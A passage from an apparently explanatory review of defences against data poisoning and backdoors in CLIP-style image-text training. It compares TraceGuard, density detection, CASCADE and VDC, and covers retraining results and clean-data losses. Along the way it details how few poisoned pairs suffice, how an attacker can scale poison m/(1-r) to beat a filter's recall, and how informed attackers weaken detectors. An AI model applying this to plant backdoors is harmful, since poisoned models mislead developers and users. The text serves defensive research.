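The last two features are the share of the dataset that contains the pair's most common phrase and the increase in neighbour support when TraceGuard deletes a phrase from the text. If an attacker adds a drink slogan to captions of dogs, deleting the slogan makes a caption more like those of other dog photos.

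No single feature works for every attack. With each feature set to flag 5% of the clean pairs, Li's team caught 90% of the Shadowcast poison using neighbour disagreement and all of the Text-Guided Backdoor poison using phrase frequency. For BadCLIP, the best feature caught only 28%. Averaging the features would dilute a strong signal with weak ones, so TraceGuard combines them into five rankings and counts how many of those rankings place a pair in the top 10%.

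That count, from 0 to 5, helps to determine how much data to remove. TraceGuard takes one ranking as a base and tries cutting off its top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on up to 70%. For each share p, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count inside the cut minus the average count outside. It requires a contrast of at least 1 and chooses the share that maximises p(c − 2). In an invented example:

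| Share of data cut | Contrast | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.040 |

TraceGuard starts with the top-ranked 10% of pairs and checks whether many of them share a phrase that is rare in the dataset. If they do, it can replace the initial set with all pairs that contain the phrase. If the text doesn't help, it checks for a sharp drop in one of the features just below the highest-ranked pairs. For MP-Nav, the initial set contained 5.0% of the poisoned pairs and 20.1% of the clean ones. After this refinement, the final set contained all of the poisoned pairs and only 4.4% of the clean ones.

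### TraceGuard and a vision-language judge

Across the 19 attack configurations of Li and colleagues, TraceGuard removed 98.44% of the poison on average and 5.38% of the clean pairs. They compared it with VDC, whose language model derives answers from the picture and checks them against the text, and with the density detector, which they label Detect-CLIP. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate:

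| Attack | VDC | Detect-CLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 98.40% / 31.01% | 4.80% / 4.95% | 100% / 4.53% |
| Targeted poisoning | 32.00% / 31.01% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.81% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.78% / 31.11% | 0% / 0% | 91.33% / 4.14% |
| C2 Attack | 18.33% / 25.15% | 4.37% / 4.67% | 99.58% / 3.95% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 74.65% / 65.52% | 4.00% / 4.67% | 100% / 5.26% |
| Shadowcast | 14.00% / 23.41% | 50.00% / 4.97% | 100% / 7.39% |
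| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 14.82% / 10.03% | 3.75% / 4.99% | 100% / 0% |
| CBV (clean-label) | 8.00% / 10.59% | 12.80% / 4.93% | 90.00% / 5.79% |
| BadMLLM | 11.56% / 7.76% | 0.55% / 2.95% | 99.45% / 16.17% |
| Mean over all 19 | 46.90% / 23.04% | 7.41% / 3.76% | 98.44% / 5.38% |

VDC's average recall is less than half of TraceGuard's, and it discards about four times as many clean pairs. Like the CLIP score, VDC evaluates one pair at a time, and it discards a lot of clean text that was not meant to describe the image. It removed 65.52% of the clean pairs in the dataset for the Text-Guided Backdoor, where the text specifies how a search result should differ from the image.

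TraceGuard's lowest recall across the 19 configurations was 90%. It found every poisoned pair and removed no clean ones in three attacks, including the Concept-Guided Backdoor. In that attack, the repeated target phrase was probably almost enough on its own to identify the poisoned pairs.

The team used the same settings for all 19 attacks, which is better than adjusting them to each one. But results on these attacks may still have influenced the design, so a test on attacks published later would be more convincing. The 19 also don't include the clean-label patch attack on CLIP that Huang's team tested. That attack could be difficult for TraceGuard to detect, because its varied, truthful captions share no unusual phrase and agree with the captions of similar pictures.

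### Conflicting results for density detection

The density detector looks nearly perfect in one paper and almost useless in another:

| Test | Poisoning rate | Mean result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.01% to 0.1% | AUROC of 0.994 with DAO |
| Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 0.01% to 0.1% | AUROC of 0.915 with DAO |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.5% | AUROC of 0.9294 with DAO |
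| Li and colleagues | Varies by attack | Recall of 7.41% at a false positive rate of 3.76% |

The AUROC of 0.9294 reported by Chen and colleagues is hard to interpret. They say they reran all the defences under the same settings, but their DAO values for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG match the ViT-B/16 values of Huang and colleagues to the last digit, even though Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and more poison. New runs would be unlikely to match so exactly, so these four values may come from the older paper.

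Two of these AUROCs also conflict with other figures in the same table. If a detector catches all the poison while losing a share f of the clean pairs, its AUROC must be at least 1 − f. DAO loses 2.06% of the clean pairs for BadNets and 3.33% for Blended, so its AUROCs should be at least 0.979 and 0.967, but they are listed as 0.9527 and 0.8450. Its average AUROC on the other five attacks is 0.930, so the doubtful values barely affect the overall mean. Still, this comparison is weak evidence that DAO does worse on a ResNet-50 than its developers found.

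The gap between 0.994 and a recall of 7.41% is much larger, partly because the two teams tested different sets of attacks. Li and colleagues included many attacks on fine-tuned models, which the density detector's developers never tested. But on the patch attack, which both teams tested, the detector's recall was still only 4.80% at a false positive rate of 4.95%, about what discarding pairs at random would achieve.

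The removal budget doesn't explain this. Detect-CLIP removed about 5% of most datasets, and on a ResNet-50 the original detector caught 95% of the patched pictures while losing only 0.25% of the clean ones. A high poisoning rate doesn't explain it either. The CLIP-score filter in the same test caught 97.40% of the patch poison and removed 4.55% of the clean pairs. If it removed 5% of the dataset in total, as its results suggest, the poisoning rate p satisfies

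$$0.05=0.974\,p+0.0455\,(1-p)$$

so p is about 0.5%. The density detector still worked at ten times that rate in its own paper.

The embeddings are the most likely cause. The method depends on a model that has learned the trigger and moved the patched pictures away from the others. An encoder that never trained on the poison would not have learned this separation. Li's team measured image density in their frozen ViT-B/32 for five attacks, and in four of them the values for poisoned and clean pictures almost coincided. They say they used official implementations and recommended settings, where available, for the rival defences, but that doesn't establish which model supplied Detect-CLIP's embeddings. If they trained one on the poisoned data, it learned from a sample of 100,000 CC3M pairs instead of 2.3 million, and its embeddings may have been too crude to isolate the patch.

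The explanation isn't complete, because Detect-CLIP caught half of the Shadowcast poison even though image density in the frozen encoder barely changed in that attack. In three of the 19 configurations, Detect-CLIP removed no pairs, which suggests a problem with its settings or threshold, but leaving those three out raises its mean recall only to 8.8%. The discrepancy would be easy to investigate by running the detector twice on the same poisoned dataset, once with embeddings from a frozen public model and once with embeddings from a model trained on that dataset. Until then, the strong results apply only to the procedure Huang and colleagues used, including the training run.

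### Rare poison, clean datasets and informed attackers

TraceGuard automatically determines how much to remove, but this doesn't help if its features rank the wrong pairs highest. Li's team varied the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++ and found that TraceGuard missed the poison at all four nonzero rates they tested below 5%. This is a serious weakness for web data, where an attacker might control 0.01% of the data.

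It is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where TraceGuard found every BadCLIP++ pair. The CLIP-score filter's recall and false positive rate for that attack imply a poisoning rate of only about 0.3%. The two experiments may have used different data or versions of the attack. Whatever the reason, TraceGuard's 100% recall doesn't show that it reliably finds BadCLIP++ pairs when they are rare.

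TraceGuard also removes data from clean datasets. It discarded 5% to 10% of those from a single source and 20% of one that combined several sources. A web crawl combines millions of sources, so its losses could be at least as high. A developer therefore can't take a large number of removed pairs as a sign of an attack. This is also true of density detection, since many of the most isolated pictures in CC3M were placeholders for missing images. TraceGuard's results also depend on the encoder, and it finds only part of the poison when a dataset contains several attacks.

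None of these detectors has a published test at the scale of LAION-5B. Li and colleagues measured TraceGuard's running time on datasets of up to about 600,000 pairs, CASCADE's main test used 3.3 million pairs, and the density detector's largest test used CC12M. TraceGuard already needs approximate neighbour search above 30,000 examples. A false positive rate of 5.38% would remove about 125 million clean pairs from LAION-5B's English part. A developer who already discards most of a crawl could accept that loss.

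Attackers who know how a detector works can make it less effective. CASCADE's AUROC fell from 0.9867 to between 0.9385 and 0.9577 against such attackers. TraceGuard was less robust, and its recall dropped from nearly complete to very low in some tests. In one of those tests the attack also lost most of its strength, but in another it remained strong enough to benefit from the poison TraceGuard missed. Huang's team found that their density detector withstood an informed attacker, but the test let the attacker interfere with training, so it doesn't show what someone could achieve by changing only the data.

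## How much poison must be removed to stop an attack

Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 poisoned pairs, the most that Yao and colleagues assume an attacker could upload. Even if a filter removes 95% of them, 500 go into training. That is more than twice the number that gave the patch backdoor a 100% success rate in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

More generally, if an attacker plants M pairs and the filter's recall is r, then (1 − r)M pairs remain. If the attack needs m pairs to work, the filter stops it only when

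$$(1-r)M<m,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r>1-\frac{m}{M}$$

The next table applies this to 10,000 planted pairs, using numbers that have sufficed in published attacks on CLIP:

| Attack | Pairs that sufficed | Recall must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, false captions (worked in 40% of attempts) | 3 | 99.97% |
| Patch, false captions, up to about a million training pairs | 75 | 99.25% |
| Patch, false captions, 2.3 million training pairs | 230 | 97.7% |
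| Patch, clean-label, 2.3 million training pairs | about 1,600 | 84% |

Fewer pairs might also have worked, so a filter may need to remove a larger share of the poison. An attacker who knows the filter's recall, r, can also compensate by planting m/(1 − r) pairs, where m is the number that must survive filtering. At 95% recall, that is 20 times as many pairs, but for a targeted attack that works with three pairs, it is only 60.

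The calculation treats the surviving pairs as typical, which they may not be. A filter tends to miss the least suspicious pairs, which may teach the false association less well. A patched photo of a fruit bowl might pass with a banana caption, but the model can partly match the photo to the caption without using the patch. Retraining on the filtered data tests whether the surviving pairs are less effective.

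### Retraining after density filtering

Huang's team used DAO, which ranks images by how isolated their embeddings are. They removed the top 10% of each poisoned CC3M dataset, about 230,000 pairs, and trained a CLIP model from scratch on the rest. All the models had a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
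| Patch, false captions | 100% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| Wave pattern | 67.3% | 0.2% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Slight warp | 83.8% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Faint second picture | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| "Nashville" colour filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
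| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |

The success rate fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks. The two exceptions both use a colour filter that makes the whole picture look as if it had been through Instagram's Nashville filter. One uses only this filter, and the other has three triggers and three targets, with the filter as one of the triggers.

The number of poisoned pairs that must survive filtering for an attack to work depends on the attack. Poor detection doesn't explain the exceptions, since DAO can catch 95% of the colour-filter poison while removing only 0.27% of the clean pairs. After a 10% cut, at most about 115 of the 2,300 colour-filter pairs remained. More than 80 of the 1,600 clean-label pairs also remained, but that attack had no success. Clean-label poison probably needs more surviving pairs because the model learns less from each one.

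Huang and colleagues report that removing 1% of the data was enough to stop the patch attack, and 5% was enough for other triggers. They also retrained on the filtered data with an added objective that makes the model learn from individual images or captions as well as from pairs. This reduced the two exceptions to 0.3% and 0.2% and raised ImageNet accuracy to at least 17.4% for every attack. Developers can therefore rely partly on the training method to stop attacks.

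Removing 10% of the pairs reduced accuracy only slightly. Average ImageNet accuracy across the nine attacks fell from 16.6% to 16.4%. In a second test, simple classifiers were trained on the models' image embeddings for seven datasets. Their average accuracy changed by at most one percentage point for most attacks, but fell from 57.3% to 54.2% for the attack with three triggers and one target. CC3M contains many useless pairs, such as notices that an image is no longer available, and removing those does no harm. The models are also weak because 2.3 million pairs is little data for CLIP, so a stronger model might lose a different amount of accuracy.

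### Retraining with CASCADE

Chen and colleagues also retrained models on CC3M for their nine attacks. With unfiltered data, the attacks had an average success rate of 80.37%. Filtering with CASCADE, which looks for captions that resemble those of the most mismatched pairs, reduced this to 0.12%.

| Training data | Mean attack success | Mean ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs only | Not applicable | 59.69% |
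| Poisoned, unfiltered | 80.37% | 58.90% |
| Filtered with DAO | 3.71% | 56.07% |
| Filtered with CASCADE's first stage only | 14.00% | 30.15% |
| Filtered with both stages of CASCADE | 0.12% | 58.17% |

The fourth row comes from a model trained only on the pairs that CASCADE's first stage accepts as clearly clean. This stage discards so much unpoisoned data that accuracy falls by almost half, yet BadCLIP still succeeds 89.27% of the time and the label-consistent attack 36.72%. The second stage recovers most of the unpoisoned pairs and finds more of the poison, so the full method gives higher accuracy and lower attack success.

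In another test at the same poisoning rate, CASCADE missed between 0.9% and 1.8% of the poison for four of the attacks, or about 150 to 290 pairs. If it missed as many before the retraining test, those pairs had no effect, because all four attacks had a success rate of 0.00%. That seems to contradict the opening example, in which 230 pairs were enough for a perfect backdoor.

This is partly because the 230 pairs used a simple patch. For two of the four attacks here, the faint overlay and the warp, Huang's team used about 2,300 pairs. The training also differed. Chen's team apparently fine-tuned an already trained CLIP model, since theirs reached nearly 60% on ImageNet and models trained from scratch on CC3M reach about 17%. They also used a learning rate a thousand times lower than Huang's, and 10 passes through the data instead of 30. A model that changes so little during training probably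 needs more poison to learn a backdoor, so an amount of leftover poison that is harmless in fine-tuning could still do harm in training from scratch.

### High recall, same attack

Li and colleagues filtered the data with TraceGuard, which combines several traces of repetition across a dataset, and then retrained models for all 19 of their attack configurations. Attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. Two of those 17 attacks had hardly worked without a defence. CorruptEncoder had succeeded 0.02% of the time and CBV 4.4%, and both rates were slightly higher after filtering.

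The two failures were TokenSwap, which still succeeded 39.2% of the time, and ToxicTextCLIP, the attack with fluent false captions. ToxicTextCLIP's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0% even though TraceGuard had removed 91.33% of its poison. The recall figures for this attack are all multiples of 1/900, which suggests there were 900 poisoned pairs and TraceGuard missed 78. In a dataset of roughly 100,000 pairs, that leaves a poisoning rate of almost 0.08%, about eight times the rate at which the patch attack worked.

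To find out whether the missed pairs were responsible, Li's team used their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned. They trained further models after removing different sets of pairs, and did the same for Shadowcast, whose altered pictures have true captions:

| Pairs removed | ToxicTextCLIP success | ToxicTextCLIP clean accuracy | Shadowcast success | Shadowcast clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
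| None | 81.16% | 83.00% | 97.17% | 90.17% |
| Everything TraceGuard selected | 91.72% | 81.55% | 0.17% | 72.00% |
| Only the poison TraceGuard detected | 78.98% | 84.95% | 0.17% | 69.67% |
| All the poison | 1.55% | 84.67% | 0.17% | 69.50% |
| Random clean pairs | 94.42% | 84.73% | 98.17% | 93.00% |

Removing more than nine tenths of the ToxicTextCLIP poison barely weakened the attack, but removing the rest almost eliminated it. The likely reason is that once a model has been trained on enough poisoned pairs to learn the association, extra pairs add little, so a filter can remove the surplus without weakening the attack.

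The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because each figure comes from one training run. The undefended attack succeeded 81.16% of the time here and 93.1% in the main comparison, so the apparent rise after filtering may be due to chance. TokenSwap's success rate after filtering varied even more, at 39.2% in the main comparison, 6.27% in this control and 4.40% in a third test, although recall was 92.13% in all three.

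Filters that remove nearly the same share of the poison can still differ in how much they weaken the attack. A CLIP-score filter removed 93.67% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison and lowered the attack's success rate by 46 points. VDC, which uses a language model to check whether the picture and text match, removed 93.78% but left the success rate unchanged. Each filter missed about 56 pairs. The pairs VDC missed may have been more harmful, or the training runs may have differed by chance; the experiment can't show which.

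In the Shadowcast columns, filtering stopped the attack but lowered clean accuracy from 90.17% to 72.00%. Accuracy fell just as far when the researchers removed only the poisoned pairs and kept every clean one, so clean pairs removed by mistake weren't the main cause. Because Shadowcast's captions describe their pictures truthfully, the poisoned pairs may also have taught the model something useful about the people or objects they show. A drop in accuracy after filtering therefore doesn't prove that the filter removed clean pairs by mistake.

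### Choosing how much to remove

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, a developer doesn't know which pairs are poisoned and can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger and the target. After retraining, the developer can check only ordinary accuracy, which a working backdoor barely affects.

The simplest policy is to remove a fixed share of the data. Li and colleagues compared a fixed 5% cut with TraceGuard's adaptive choice on five attacks. PoisonedEncoder, in the last row, was first designed for models that learn from images alone.

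| Attack | Success, nothing removed | Success, fixed 5% cut | Success, TraceGuard | What TraceGuard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31.14% | 58.86% | 0.91% | 10% of the data |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68.30% | 68.51% | 0.00% | The poison and nothing else |
| BadCLIP++ | 91.40% | 84.60% | 3.20% | 5% of the data |
| MP-Nav | 94.33% | 74.33% | 0.67% | 5% of the data |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 0.00% | All the poison and 10% of the clean pairs |

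The fixed cut left success rates between 58.86% and 100%. TraceGuard also removed 5% of the data for BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, but it did better on those two because it removed different pairs. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't help against BadCLIP++. Over three training runs, average success was 88.80% with random removal, 88.67% with no removal and 4.20% with TraceGuard.

The amount of data removed is decisive when much of the dataset is poisoned. When BadCLIP++ poisoned 20% of a dataset, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.20% to 4.00%. A 5% cut could remove at most a quarter of the poison, and it left the success rate at 97.60%.

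Adapting the cutoff can also remove too little poison or too much clean data. For the Concept-Guided Backdoor, TraceGuard caught all the poison at a 10% poisoning rate but only 3.38% of it at a 20% rate, so the attack still succeeded 90.35% of the time. For TokenSwap at a 25% rate, it caught all the poison but removed half the dataset, including a third of the clean pairs. At the low BadCLIP++ rates where TraceGuard missed all the poison, it still removed 10% of each dataset.

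Even a filter set to the exact poisoning rate can miss nearly half the poison. Li's team compared TraceGuard with simply removing the top half of a single ranking when TokenSwap had poisoned 50% of the data. Both methods removed the same amount of data, but TraceGuard caught 92.13% of the poison, while the single ranking caught only 50.80%.

In a web crawl, an attacker might control one pair in 10,000, so even a 1% cut would remove 100 times as many pairs as the attacker controls. The developer then mostly has to decide how much clean data to discard in case the ranking by suspicion score is imperfect. Huang and colleagues removed about 1,000 pairs for every patched pair they had planted, and accuracy hardly fell. They suggest setting the threshold from the mean and spread of the suspicion scores, or adjusting it to balance accuracy against security, though a developer who doesn't know the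 attack can measure only accuracy.

### What a dataset without poison loses

Filtering has drawbacks even if nobody has attacked the dataset. Li's team ran TraceGuard on clean data from three sources separately, then on a mixture of four sources in equal amounts. One source, COCO, contains everyday photos with human-written captions. Another, CIRR, which they tested only in the mixture, contains sentences about how one picture should differ from another.

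| Clean data | Removed when filtered alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| COCO, training part | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| CIRR | Not tested alone | 25.77% |
| Whole mixture | Not applicable | 20.00% |

Whether a clean pair looks suspicious depends on the data around it. CC3M lost eight times as large a share of its pairs in the mixture as it did alone. The two COCO parts made up half the mixture and resemble each other, so CC3M's web captions probably stood out.

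Removals weren't more trustworthy when several warning signs agreed. In clean CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43.46% of the pairs that ranked in the top 10% on at least three of its six features, though none of those pairs were poisoned.

Li and colleagues warn that unequal removal can change the make-up of a dataset, and that removing a pair doesn't prove its contributor was malicious. They report losses by source, not by language or by the people pictured, so the effect on particular groups must be inferred. The detectors flag isolation, repetition, and captions unlike those of similar pictures, and legitimate but uncommon pairs can have all three traits. A picture of a traditional garment with few photos online may be far from its neighbours. A small museum may end every caption with the same unusual phrase. A Welsh caption may look out of place if similar pictures all have English ones. The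 CLIP-score step favours English captions, so it may already have removed some pairs like the Welsh one.

These losses would hardly show up in ordinary accuracy tests. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of test pictures, so a model that lost all ability to recognise one class would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Failing to recognise a garment that isn't an ImageNet class wouldn't directly affect the score. Before deleting anything, a developer could compare removal rates across languages, websites and subjects, and inspect large groups of similar pairs by hand. Huang and colleagues also suggest training on the removed pairs with a method designed to resist poison, which would keep some of the value of the clean pairs among them.

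### Whether larger datasets need more poison

The share of poisoned pairs a filter must remove depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of them or a fixed share of the dataset. An attacker who controls 0.01% of LAION-400M has about 40,000 pairs. If 300 are enough to poison a dataset of that size, the filter must remove more than 99.25% of the attacker's pairs to stop the attack. If the attack needs the full 0.01%, removing even a modest share of them could weaken it.

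Evidence from language models suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This number stayed nearly constant even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

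The closest experiment on image-text training is by Carlini and Terzis, who used datasets of up to 3 million pairs. Enlarging the dataset weakened a backdoor made with 75 poisoned pairs but not one made with 300, so the effect of a fixed number of poisoned pairs didn't always stay constant. Unlike the language-model study, their experiment didn't enlarge the model along with the dataset.

The only comparison at a larger scale is the targeted attack by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M. They replaced only 1,000 pictures, but they didn't repeat the attack with fewer pictures or on datasets of other sizes. A patch backdoor might also behave differently, because the model has to learn to recognise the patch on any picture rather than misread one particular picture.
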